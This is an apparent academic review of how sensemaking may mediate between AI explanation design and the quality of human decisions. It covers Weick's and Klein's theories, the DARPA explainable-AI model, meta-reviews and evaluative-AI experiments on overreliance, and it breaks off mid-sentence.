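# Sensemaking as a mediator between AI design and decision quality: conceptual models and evidence

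## What sensemaking is, and the claim that it links AI design to decision quality

Sensemaking is the process by which a person notices something unclear or unexpected, builds an account of it, and tests and revises that account. Scholars of organisations have written about it since the late 1960s, and computer scientists and psychologists later developed their own versions, mostly without today's AI in mind. The idea matters for AI because many systems produce output that a person must interpret before making a decision. Many researchers hold that a well-designed system leads to better decisions because it helps that person make sense of the output.

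Suppose a radiologist reading a chest X-ray sees a small spot and thinks it is an old scar. The hospital's AI software draws a box round the spot, marks it as probable cancer with 87 per cent confidence, and notes its irregular edge. She looks again. She may now see the irregular edge, drop the idea of a scar and order a CT scan. Or she may remember that the patient had pneumonia two years ago, find the same spot on the old film and keep her view. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied this kind of work among radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital, who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age.

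The box, the confidence score, the line about the edge and the timing of their appearance are design features, things the builder can change in what the user sees or does. The line about the edge is also an explanation, because it gives information about why the system produced this output. Other explanations describe how a system works in general. "Old scar" is the radiologist's frame, the story she uses to organise the facts. She is sensemaking when she looks again, searches for the old film and weighs one against the other. Decision quality is how good her final call is on whether to scan.

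### Where the idea comes from

The best-known account of sensemaking is that of Karl Weick, an organisation theorist at the University of Michigan. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, a look back at his own theory, Weick (2020) quotes the commonly used definition: "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". "Retrospective" means that people act first and work out afterwards what they were doing. "Plausible" means that the account has to be good enough to carry on with, but does not have to be true. Weick's 1995 book, *Sensemaking in Organizations*, lists seven properties of sensemaking, including that it is social and that plausibility drives it more than accuracy does.

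Weick discusses an incident in April 1994 in which two American F-15 pilots over Iraq shot down two friendly helicopters, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, whose analysis of the incident Weick admires, came to think that "why did they decide to fire?" was the wrong question, and that it was better to ask what the pilots took the situation to mean. On this view, sensemaking comes before the decision and does much to determine it, which supports the idea that AI designers should care about sensemaking. But the pilots did make sense of what they saw, and they were wrong. Nothing in Weick's account implies that more sensemaking brings a person closer to the truth. A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis could settle a radiologist's doubts when it ought to raise them.

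*The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993), by Russell, Stefik and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, takes a more practical approach, from computer science. It defines sensemaking as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer the questions a task poses. A representation is whatever form a person puts the facts into, such as a table or a set of categories. The paper's main case is a Xerox team that had to design one general training course on laser printers from the documentation of 21 different machines, at 300 to 6,000 pages per machine. The team drew up a standard form for describing a printer, tried filling it in, and kept finding facts that had no place on it, which the paper calls "residue". The team redrew the form because of this residue, and it went through four versions. Under the third, two people could still describe the same printer quite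 differently, because it was unclear what was a subsystem and what was a component. The paper uses the term "learning loop" for this cycle of searching for a form, filling it in and changing it when the data do not fit.

Design affects how much effort sensemaking takes. Extracting the data and filling in the forms took more than 75 per cent of the project's time. Once that was done, a program could sort similar parts into groups, and the course designers could take in two to three times as many properties of each printer as before. They estimated that, with a second tool, they tried about ten times as many orderings of the topics as in earlier courses, and Russell and colleagues report a perceptible gain in the quality of the course. The 1993 paper therefore already makes the whole claim on a small scale, that better tools reduce the effort of sensemaking and that this improves the result.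 The evidence for the improvement is the weakest part, since it rests on the team's own impression of its work.

The data-frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and his collaborators fits the radiologist best. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) starts from the premise that people always come to events with some perspective, however minimal. This perspective, called a frame, can be a story, a map, a script or an organisational diagram. The frame determines what counts as data, and the data in turn force changes in the frame. A doctor who thinks the spot is a scar will look for it on an old film, while one who thinks it is a tumour will look at the nearby lymph nodes.

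Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, worked this out in more detail, using scenario exercises and interviews with officers as well as 14 accounts by people who had got lost while driving. They found that one or two key facts, which they call anchors, tend to bring the first frame to mind. After that they distinguish six activities, and the radiologist could engage in any of them:

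- She elaborates the frame when she adds to the scar story, for instance by recalling the pneumonia.
- She questions it when the software's box clashes with what she expected.
- She preserves it when she explains the box away ("it always flags scars").
- She compares frames when she holds scar and tumour side by side and looks for evidence that would separate them.
- She seeks a frame when neither story works and she has to find another.
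- She reframes when she gives up the scar for the tumour, and an edge she had ignored becomes evidence.

Preserving, which here means explaining the box away, is the right response if the software is wrong. If the software is right, the same behaviour is what Sieck and colleagues call a fixation error, and one mistake then tends to lead to others, as when a lost driver misidentifies one landmark after another. An observer who watched only the process might not be able to tell which was happening.

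### Where the accounts disagree

*Making Sense of Sensemaking in Organization Studies* (Brown, Colville and Pye, 2015) reports no single agreed definition of sensemaking, only a rough consensus that it covers the ways people seek a plausible understanding of confusing events. Scholars disagree about where this happens. Some place it in the schemas and mental maps in one person's head, others in interactions between people, and others in language itself. Russell's form-filling and Klein's frames fit most easily with the first view, although the printer work was done by a team. If the social view is right, the radiologist's conversation with the colleague at the next screen is part of her sensemaking, and an experiment with one volunteer alone at a computer misses it.

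Researchers also disagree about whether sensemaking needs a trigger. According to Sandberg and Tsoukas (2020) in *Sensemaking Reconsidered*, the mainstream view is that sensemaking happens in episodes, when something interrupts an activity and people deliberately search for a way to restore it. They think this is too narrow and add an "immanent" kind, which goes on while people are absorbed in routine work. Their example is the operators who feed a ball mill in a nickel plant. While the mill runs smoothly, the operators respond to it without deliberating. A brief disturbance makes them pay attention, and a lasting one makes them step back and analyse the machine as a set of parts. Sieck and colleagues are closer to the mainstream view, since they hold that some anomaly or uncertainty usually triggers sensemaking.

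This distinction has practical consequences for AI. Suppose the software and the radiologist both mistake the spot for a scar. On the triggered view, there may be no sensemaking for an explanation to improve, because nothing has surprised her. A researcher who held that view would look mainly at cases where the software's output differs from the person's judgment. On the immanent view, she makes sense of every scan, including routine ones, and the software's design affects how she interprets each one.

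Researchers also disagree about whether a situation has a correct meaning to discover. Brown and colleagues distinguish sensemaking from interpretation because interpretation assumes that a meaning already exists, whereas people who make sense of a situation also partly create it by acting on it. Medical diagnosis is mostly discovery, since a biopsy can usually show whether a spot was cancer. But a manager who uses an AI forecast to reorganise a department helps to bring about the future she was trying to predict.

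### Understanding, mental models, trust and reliance

Experiments on AI advice often measure one of these four instead of sensemaking, so the distinctions matter. Sensemaking is a process that may or may not end in understanding, which is a state. The radiologist can reach a correct understanding with hardly any effort because a colleague tells her the answer, or she can work hard at the image and stay puzzled. Asking her afterwards how well she understood the output shows how she feels about the result, but little about how she reached it.

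A mental model is a person's set of beliefs about how a system works. Sieck and colleagues define it as an internal representation that lets someone describe, explain and predict what the system does. A mental model of AI covers how the software works and when it fails. The radiologist therefore has both a frame about this patient ("old scar") and a mental model of the software ("it over-calls scars"), which are easy to confuse. The frame is influenced by her model of the software. That model is probably incomplete. Sieck and colleagues concluded that even most experts have no complete model of a complex system and instead combine fragments, such as rules of thumb and local links of cause and effect, as a situation requires.

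Trust is an attitude towards the system, and reliance is what the person does with its output. A person can have one without the other. For example, a radiologist may distrust the software and still follow it because she is tired, or because she fears a lawsuit if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described his field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Neither trust nor reliance requires sensemaking, since a person can follow every output without thinking about any of them.

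### What counts as a good decision

Where a right answer exists, the simplest measure of decision quality is accuracy, but it can mislead. Suppose a radiologist alone is right on 80 scans out of 100, her software alone is right on 90, and the two together are right on 88. The software has raised her accuracy, but she would have been right on two more scans if she had accepted all of its outputs.

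A second measure, appropriate reliance, explains how this can happen. It means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose the radiologist reached the right answer on 85 of the 90 scans where the software was right, and on 3 of the 10 where it was wrong. She rejected good advice on five scans. On seven she went along with the software's mistake, which is called overreliance. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes research in the journal *Radiology* suggesting that physicians are prone to overreliance when the software marks a particular area of an X-ray.

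Under a stricter standard, which researchers call complementarity, the pair must beat both the human alone and the AI alone, which in the example means scoring more than 90. This standard assumes that people and machines have different strengths, and *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* ties success to clearly defined roles for each rather than constantly blending their judgements. A design can easily pass the first test and fail this one, so the claim that "the AI improved decisions" means little without knowing the comparison.

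Sometimes no right answer is available, or the decision itself produces the outcome. In Weick's example from intensive care, doctors predict that a baby born at 22 or 23 weeks will die and withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the baby dies. The prediction looks accurate, but nobody can know how likely the baby was to survive with full treatment. In such cases one can only judge how sound the process was, for example, whether the person considered alternatives or asked the questions that mattered.

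A sound sensemaking process does not always lead to an accurate answer. Sieck and colleagues gave soldiers and laypeople a real case from Kosovo, where US forces had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. As the Army withdrew the armoured escorts, ridership fell from 60–80 students a day to 10. Participants with field experience were three to four times as likely as the others to ask why the students had stopped riding, or who was really making the decision. These were the right questions, because the students' mothers were keeping them at home. But the experienced participants were no more likely to name the family as the cause, and only three people in the study did. With so few correct answers, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in accuracy, so it does not show that good questions are useless. It does show that scoring people's questions can give different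 results from scoring their answers.

Sieck and colleagues recount an experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar that provides evidence on the other side. Participants started with a wrong hypothesis about how genes control other genes and ran simulated experiments that contradicted it. Those who tried to explain the odd results tended to find the real mechanism, while those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never did.

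### The claim as two links

The claim is that a design feature changes how a person makes sense of an AI output, and that this change improves the decision. In statistical terms, this makes sensemaking a mediator, a variable that a cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Both links have to hold. If the radiologist never reads the line about the irregular edge, or reads it without changing her thinking, the first link fails, even if her decision is good. The second fails if the line leads her to re-examine the image carefully for ten minutes but her decisions don't improve.

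Whitelock-Wainwright, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration into physician and surgeon data sensemaking*, make a similar claim about the electronic data that doctors receive on their own clinical performance. They argue that the way a hospital communicates the data can affect how doctors make sense of them, which in turn affects what the doctors learn and how they perform later. Their search found 8,829 articles, and none of the 11 they kept had examined sensemaking directly. The reviewers instead used sensemaking theory to interpret what doctors had said about their data, which is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis but provides only weak evidence for it.

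A design can also affect decisions without going through sensemaking. The box on the X-ray might draw the radiologist's eye to a spot she had missed, or she might copy the software's answer to save time. Researchers call the part of the effect that passes through the mediator, here sensemaking, the indirect effect and the rest the direct effect. An experiment in which explanations raise accuracy does not by itself support the claim, because the whole gain could be a direct effect. Researchers also have to measure sensemaking, and they can then use statistical tests to estimate how much of the effect passes through it.

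A mediator is easily confused with a moderator, which makes an effect stronger or weaker without transmitting it. Experience is a likely moderator. A radiologist with twenty years of experience may gain more than a first-year trainee from an AI explanation that mentions irregular edges, or less if she had already noticed them, but the explanation doesn't change how experienced she is. Sensemaking can be either a moderator or a mediator, depending on what a researcher measures. A radiologist's general habit of thinking things through exists before she sees the explanation, so it can only moderate the explanation's effect. But the explanation could change whether she retrieves this patient's earlier film, so that action could be part of a mediator.

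## Models in which explanation changes understanding and understanding changes the decision

Several models describe a one-way chain in which an explanation changes what the user understands, and that understanding changes the user's decision. In these models, the line about the irregular edge affects the radiologist's decision only if it teaches her something about how the software judges spots and she uses that knowledge when deciding whether to order a scan.

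*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) reduces two such models to a common form in which explanatory information leads to understanding, and understanding helps people get what they want from the system. One model, from *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* by Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), takes the perspective of the various groups with a stake in AI. These groups may want good decisions, but they may also want safety, security and an easy way to find faults. The other model, from the psychologist Robert Hoffman and his colleagues, describes understanding in more detail.

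### The DARPA model

Hoffman's group worked for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme, which began in May 2017. Eleven teams built AI systems that could explain their outputs to users such as intelligence analysts who have to decide which of an algorithm's many alerts to pursue. Hoffman's team, which included Gary Klein, the psychologist behind the data-frame theory, studied how explanations affect the people who receive them.

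Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe four boxes:

- Explanation goodness covers qualities such as completeness and logic, which an expert can often judge without watching anyone use the system.
- The user's mental model is something researchers can test, by asking users to predict what the system will do or to draw how it works.
- Performance is how well the work goes with the explanation compared with how it goes without, for the AI alone and for the person and the AI together.
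- Trust and reliance mostly cover the user's attitude towards the system, although researchers can also infer them from how people use it.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues have published different accounts of how trust relates to performance. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) proposes that good and satisfying explanations give users a good mental model, which in turn produces both appropriate trust and good performance. It also lists the hypothesis that trust may affect performance. A year later, Mueller and colleagues drew trust as a result of better mental models and better performance. They never quite settled whether trust comes before a decision or after it. A radiologist may accept today's output because she trusts the software, or she may trust the software because it helped her find a tumour yesterday. Researchers testing for mediation need to know the order, because a mediator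 must come before the outcome.

The best evidence for the chain in the 2019 review is a 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people corrected a music recommender's choices by giving feedback on things like tempo and popularity. Participants who got a proper introduction to how the recommender worked quickly built sound mental models, while those without one did not do so over five days. This supports the link from explanation to understanding. The link from understanding to performance also has some support, since the people whose mental models improved most were better and faster at adjusting the recommender. Yet Mueller and colleagues also report that the group with the richer explanations did not do better at correcting it, and they suspect that the most effective participants learned by using it. The experimenters controlled only who got the explanations, not whose understanding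 improved, so keen participants may simply have learned more and also tuned their recommenders more carefully.

Evidence beyond this experiment is limited. Mueller and colleagues found that few studies examined mental models directly, and some used a mental workload questionnaire instead. No study compared its explanations with deliberately bad ones. In most of the experiments, participants saw reasons for individual outputs and had to work out how the system operated in general. The DARPA model has no component for this process, which is close to sensemaking.

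The 2018 report does discuss part of the process. Hoffman and colleagues write that surprise can make people curious and lead them to seek a better account, much as an anomaly makes someone question a frame. They also warn that an explanation can suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental model, for instance by giving the user too much detail or no way to ask questions. People also use "knowledge shields", arguments that protect an oversimplified understanding from correction, and the radiologist's "it always flags scars" could be one.

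Hoffman and colleagues say the link from understanding to performance is "not to be taken for granted". They cite work by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) reports conflicting results on whether a proper mental model helps performance, but concludes that the two are correlated overall. It also cites a study where the order in which people saw the system's correct and wrong outputs affected their mental models and performance more than the explanations did.

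In the 2018 report, Hoffman and colleagues suggest measuring mental models in 10 to 12 participants and, if those with good models also perform well, using performance as a substitute for the mental model in later studies. This saves a lot of interviewing, but the later studies couldn't test whether a better mental model leads to better performance, because the same score would serve as both mediator and outcome.

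In its own evaluations, DARPA planned to compare systems that gave full explanations, partial explanations or none, along with a standard system that could not explain itself. Slides from July 2021 on the US National Academies website list lessons from the programme's user studies, which had 12,700 participants. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Task difficulty therefore moderates the effect of explanations, and a trial with easy cases could find no benefit even if the chain from explanation to understanding to decision is correct.

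### A chain assembled from 107 experiments

In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Reinhard, Li and colleagues make the most thorough attempt to fit existing experiments into a chain. They searched 20 journals and conference series in information systems and human-computer interaction and kept 74 of the 853 records they found. Following citations added 33 more, for a total of 107 experimental studies.

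Reinhard and colleagues used a scheme from 1970s psychology, stimulus-organism-response-consequences, to sort what the 107 studies had varied and measured. A stimulus acts on the organism, here the user, whose inner state leads to a response, and the response has consequences. In the radiologist's case, the stimulus is the line about the edge, the organism stage is what she makes of it, the response is that she accepts or rejects the software's output, and the consequence is a right or wrong diagnosis. The table shows how many studies fall under each heading in their published matrix. A study can count under several headings.

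| Stage | What it covers | Headings, with number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | What the experimenter changes | Explanations of why the AI gave an output (74), format and detail of explanations (49), similar cases or alternatives (23), confidence and other performance information (17) |
| Organism: view of the explanation | What the user thinks of the explanation itself | Quality (28), understanding of the explanation (10), sufficiency of information (9) |
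| Organism: view of the AI | What the user thinks of the whole system, and how the user feels when using it | Trust (51), transparency (27), usefulness (21), confidence (20), understanding of the AI (19), mental effort (15), fairness (9) |
| Response | What the user does or intends to do | Acceptance of advice (37), intention to use the system (18), detection of errors (7) |
| Consequences | How the task turns out | Task performance (35), time (19), engagement (10) |

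Of the 107 studies, 51 measured trust and only 19 measured understanding of the AI. At most 29 measured either kind of understanding, which is a small evidence base for a theory that explanations affect decisions by changing understanding.

Reinhard and colleagues split the organism stage into understanding of the explanation and understanding of the AI because they found that research does not separate the two. The radiologist can fully understand the explanation "irregular edge" and still not know when the software is likely to be wrong. A questionnaire item such as "I found this easy to understand" could refer to either kind of understanding. The review's own lists of measures show the problem, since "understandability" and "explainability" appear under both. A study that finds a gain in understanding of the explanation has not shown that anyone's mental model of the AI improved.

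The main chain drawn from the literature runs from the quality of an explanation, through understanding of the AI and perceived transparency, to reliance. Studies of the link from explanation to understanding mostly found that explanations make a system easier to understand, except where they exposed too much complexity or users lacked knowledge of the subject. Results for later links in the chain conflict. Better understanding did not always increase trust. Explanations improved task performance in some experiments, but in others they made no difference or reduced it. The suggested causes were information overload, confirmation bias or priming.

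The published matrix doesn't show how many of the 107 studies tested mediation. Reinhard and colleagues recorded mediators as they read, but the matrix has no column for them. They mention a few cases. In a 2021 study by Wilkinson and colleagues, explanations affected trust only indirectly, through perceived transparency and how good the justification seemed. In work by Cramer and colleagues on an art recommender, and in work by Silva and colleagues, perceived understanding mediated effects on trust and acceptance. These mediators are people's own ratings, used in place of any record of their sensemaking.

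The review uses the phrase "causal chain" throughout, but its limitations section disclaims any direct causation between explanations and results. This caveat is important because the review sorted variables into a plausible order without estimating how much of any effect passes from one stage to the next. Many of the experiments also used mock-ups or written scenarios instead of a working AI, which lets experimenters control accuracy but makes it harder to know how people would behave at work.

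### Mental models that develop over repeated work

A single experimental session can't show much about a radiologist who has used the same software for two years. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that research has mostly treated the person as fixed, when in fact people's mental models change as they work with an AI. They propose that a person needs three mental models, and they match each with a kind of design feature that should develop it:

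- The domain mental model is the person's understanding of the work itself. It develops when the system puts the data in context, for example with charts, summaries or groups of similar cases.
- The information-processing mental model covers how the AI turns inputs into recommendations and when those are reliable. It develops when the system's reasoning is visible, either because the AI is simple enough to read directly or because it comes with explanations.
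- Complementarity awareness is knowing when one's own judgement is better than the AI's and when it is worse. It develops through feedback on one's own results and on how they compare with the AI's.

The domain model goes beyond the usual meaning of "mental model" in research on AI, since it concerns the task and not the system.

Holstein and Satzger give the example of an engineer who monitors a manufacturing process with an AI that flags anomalies. When an alert comes in, she can tell that the AI reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a slow rise. She also knows that this pattern usually means someone opened the windows in winter, which doesn't affect product quality, and that she can judge this sort of thing better than the AI can. So she dismisses the alert. An explanation would have helped her only to see what the AI had reacted to. If she had understood exactly why the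 AI raised the alert but had not known about the windows, she might well have accepted it. Holstein and Satzger suggest that this is one reason explanations on their own often disappoint, and I think the example supports this point better than the theory around it does.

Each of Holstein and Satzger's three propositions is a full mediation claim, in which the design feature develops a person's mental model, which in turn raises the performance of the person and the AI together. They did not test the propositions, but draw on earlier studies. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people with an accurate idea of where an AI makes errors performed better with it. In another, by Spitzer and colleagues, incorrect explanations distorted people's mental models. Most existing research concerns explanations of the AI's reasoning. Researchers have hardly studied putting data in context and have only recently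 begun to study feedback.

Development can also go wrong. Oversimplified explanations may teach people a false picture of the AI, and feedback on a few unusual cases may make them overconfident. Holstein and Satzger also worry that people may gradually come to think like the AI. A radiologist whose judgement had drifted towards the software's would agree with it more often and catch fewer of its mistakes. They call for studies that follow people over time, which would be needed to detect these changes.

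In their framework, sensemaking is the activity through which people take in new information and revise their mental models, so it comes between the design feature and the mental model. A researcher could confirm all three propositions by testing people's knowledge before and after, without observing their sensemaking.

### What the chain implies

If explanations work only through understanding, an explanation that leaves understanding unchanged should leave decisions unchanged too. Confidence scores look like a counterexample. According to Reinhard and colleagues, they can help people adjust their trust to the AI's reliability, although they give no insight into its reasoning. A defender of these models could reply that a radiologist who sees a score of 87 per cent learns something about when the software fails, and that this is a kind of understanding. That is fair, but researchers have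 to define understanding before they run the experiment, or they can explain away any result.

The chain also implies that better understanding should help most when the AI is wrong. If the radiologist in the earlier example learned to always tell when her software was right or wrong, she would read five more of the 90 scans it got right correctly, and seven more of the 10 it got wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose an explanation persuaded her to accept every output but taught her nothing. She would now be right on the five scans where she had wrongly disputed the software and wrong on the three where she had rightly overruled it, so her score would rise from 88 to 90. If researchers reported only total accuracy, the explanation would appear to have succeeded. To see whether understanding contributed to the gain, they need separate results for the cases where the AI was right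 and where it was wrong.

The evidence on those cases is mixed. Slides on the National Academies website report that explanations were more helpful when the AI was incorrect, as the chain implies. Reinhard and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Chew in which explanations of what would have changed the AI's output reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople. But they cite other experiments in which explanations made people worse at spotting errors. In one of these, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, too much information kept people from noticing the model's mistakes even when they could predict its behaviour. This result is hard to reconcile with the chain, because predicting what a system will do is one of the standard tests of a good mental model. It suggests that people can understand a system and still fail to use that understanding to notice its mistakes.

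### Effects that bypass understanding

The main objection to these models is that an explanation can change a decision through trust or a sense of responsibility, without improving understanding. The radiologist may accept an output because software that gives reasons seems competent. Or she may accept it because she feels she would have to answer for ignoring a reason shown on the screen. This second possibility is relevant to an experiment measuring perceived transparency, trust and responsibility together.

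Evidence supports the part about trust. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* cites results in which more detailed explanations raised trust but could also lead to overreliance. A 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, quoted by Mueller and colleagues, found that giving people a true explanation of why an automated aid might err made them trust and rely on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted.

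The DARPA group answers this objection by separating justified from unjustified trust. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) holds that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it, and that justified mistrust is also a good result because users then know which tasks to keep for themselves. This is a sensible standard for judging explanations, but the objection remains because an explanation that fails the standard still changes what people do.

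Reinhard and colleagues' model accommodates the objection better because it places trust beside understanding in the organism stage, so an explanation can act through either. But this also makes it compatible with almost any result. The model doesn't include the user's own sense of responsibility; the closest item is accountability, which it counts as a measure of trust in the AI. Holstein and Satzger treat a person's general readiness to trust as a moderator, which leaves out the possibility that the explanation itself changes trust.

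If researchers measure only understanding, they count any effect that runs through trust or responsibility as part of the explanation's direct effect on the decision. The effects can also cancel each other out. An explanation might help a radiologist recognise two of the software's mistakes but also make her trust the software enough to miss two others. Her accuracy would stay the same, and researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

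## Models in which sensemaking is a loop or a shared activity

The models described so far treat understanding as a state that an explanation produces and that people then use to make a decision. Other researchers start from sensemaking theory, in which people go back and forth between facts and their accounts of those facts, often with colleagues, and keep doing so after they have acted. Their proposals mostly describe what an AI system should do to support this process, and few have been tested with users. The main exception is evaluative AI, which offers evidence for and against several answers instead of recommending one.

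### Sensible AI

Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, argue that better explanations alone will never be enough for people to use AI reliably, because much of what shapes understanding lies outside the explanation. A doctor who reads a list of the symptoms behind a diagnosis won't learn from it that the software had few similar patients in its training data, or that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the patient's family. Kaur and colleagues use each of Weick's seven properties of sensemaking to derive a claim about people who read explanations.

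| Property | What it means | What it implies for someone reading an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People make sense of events in ways that support their view of themselves | Given several explanations, people take up the one that shows them in a good light |
| Social | Other people, present or imagined, influence what a person concludes | The same explanation works differently in different teams and cultures |
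| Retrospective | People find meaning by looking back | An explanation that arrives before the person has reflected harms sensemaking |
| Enactive | People's actions create part of the situation they interpret | The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand |
| Ongoing | Sensemaking never stops, and interruptions bring emotion into it | An interruption, and the mood it causes, changes what people take from an explanation |
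| Extracted cues | People build a whole picture from a few details | Highlighting different parts leads to different understandings |
| Plausibility over accuracy | People need an account good enough to carry on with | Once an explanation seems plausible, people tend not to look for the accurate one |

One example from Kaur and colleagues is a radiologist who checks chest X-rays for COVID-19 with software that highlights the areas behind its prediction. The software highlights parts of the lungs, but also marks that only reflect how someone took the X-ray. Because the lung areas make a plausible story, she may never ask about the marks, or she may assume they appeared because the patient coughed and moved. Kaur and colleagues think she would be more likely to catch the fault if she first had to work out what the explanation might be.

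The seven claims would have different roles in a test of mediation. The timing, order and highlighting of explanations are design features, while a user's identity and social setting are more likely to be moderators. None of the seven describes a single quantity that a researcher could measure as sensemaking and test as the mediator between design and decision.

For design guidance, Kaur and colleagues turn to high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which do dangerous work with very few disasters. Weick and his colleagues found five habits in them. Their staff look out for small failures, resist simple explanations, watch closely how systems are running, train to recover from emergencies, and defer to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Kaur and colleagues draw four design ideas from these habits:

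- Seamful design shows users some of the system's complexity instead of hiding it, for instance by prompting a doctor to look at similar cases with different diagnoses.
- Inducing scepticism means getting users to ask questions, for instance by showing them the factors that mattered least to the prediction.
- Adversarial design has several people view the same output in different contexts, so that somebody is likely to object if it is wrong.
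- Continuous monitoring lets people at every level of the organisation report failures after the system is in use.

Kaur and colleagues did not test these ideas on users, and they say that their examples illustrate the properties but do not show that any property caused the outcome. The guidance is also hard to reconcile with their claim about plausibility, because a doctor who already has a good enough story has little reason to study the contrasting cases. High-reliability organisations deal with this through training and a shared habit of doubt, and it isn't clear how much of either an interface can provide.

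### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the other person has in mind and offers evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That preference is weak evidence of which tool they would use at work. Miller also cites experiments in which the designs that best reduced overreliance were the ones participants liked least.

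Miller thinks most explainable AI behaves like Bluster. He proposes tools that behave like Prudence, which he calls evaluative AI and bases on data-frame theory. These tools give a doctor evidence about the patient, whereas ordinary explanations help her judge the software. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists in support. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

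In Miller's example, a skin lesion could be any of seven conditions, and the tool highlights three likely ones. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour and scarring, and sometimes bleeds) and the evidence against it (the lesion is asymmetric, itches, and has recently changed colour). The doctor can then examine the other two highlighted conditions in the same way.

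This mock-up doesn't cover what happens if she disagrees with the evidence. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers this case by writing data-frame theory as a loop over time steps. Each step $t$ has a set of evidence $E_t$ and a set of hypotheses $\mathcal{H}_t$. Each hypothesis $H$ gets a score $s(E_t, H)$ between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the evidence. If the highest-scoring hypothesis reaches a threshold $\delta$, the loop ends with that hypothesis. If not, the next step adds evidence, hypotheses or both. The person and the AI can each contribute evidence, hypotheses and views on how much the evidence should count.

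Zheng and colleagues built a skin-cancer prototype on this plan. With a threshold of 0.8 and some invented scores, one decision could go like this:

1. A dermatologist opens an image. The software has already looked for seven visual features, such as streaks, and a heat map shows where it found them.
2. The software suggests possible diagnoses. The best is a harmless mole, but its score is only 0.6, so the search continues.
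3. The dermatologist notices streaks at the edge of the lesion that the software has missed. She marks the area, the software proposes a label for it, and she accepts the label.
4. The software recalculates with the new evidence and adds melanoma to its suggestions. It lists the evidence for and against, and displays what she has confirmed differently from what she hasn't checked.
5. She compares the two diagnoses. The mole now scores 0.3 and melanoma 0.85, so she settles on melanoma.

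She questioned her frame when she noticed the streaks and gave it up when melanoma explained the image better. But a high score means only that a diagnosis fits the evidence collected so far. If she had mistaken a shadow for streaks, the software would have based its next suggestions on her error. Zheng and colleagues planned a study with dermatologists but had not yet run it.

### User tests of evaluative AI

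*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version on 302 laypeople, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence without the prediction. The evaluative group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

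The evidence took the form of weights. The weight of a fact $x$ for a hypothesis $h$ is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A feature has a positive weight for "high" if it is more common among high-priced houses than among the rest, and a negative weight if it is rarer. The AI adds up the weights for each price category. Its model treats the features as independent, which is doubtful for a house's age and construction quality.

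| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures accuracy and confidence together. For each house, Le and colleagues squared the gap between the participant's confidence in an answer (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). They then averaged the squares, so lower scores are better. The evaluative group's advantage was statistically significant but small. Someone who always reported 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25, which is better than all three groups' averages.

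The comparison with the middle group shows that hiding the prediction was enough to reduce agreement with wrong predictions from 74 to 54 per cent. Showing evidence on all three prices hardly changed that rate, but when the AI was right, it reduced how often people departed from the AI's answer from 41 to 24 per cent.

Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which favours any design that makes people rely on the AI less. If the AI had been right on 90 houses out of 100 and people had behaved the same way, the evaluative group would have made about 27 mistakes, against 23 for the group that saw predictions, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had found the right answer. On the same assumptions, the evaluative design leads to fewer mistakes only if the AI is right less than about three-quarters of the time. However, people might rely on an AI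 more once they learned it was usually right.

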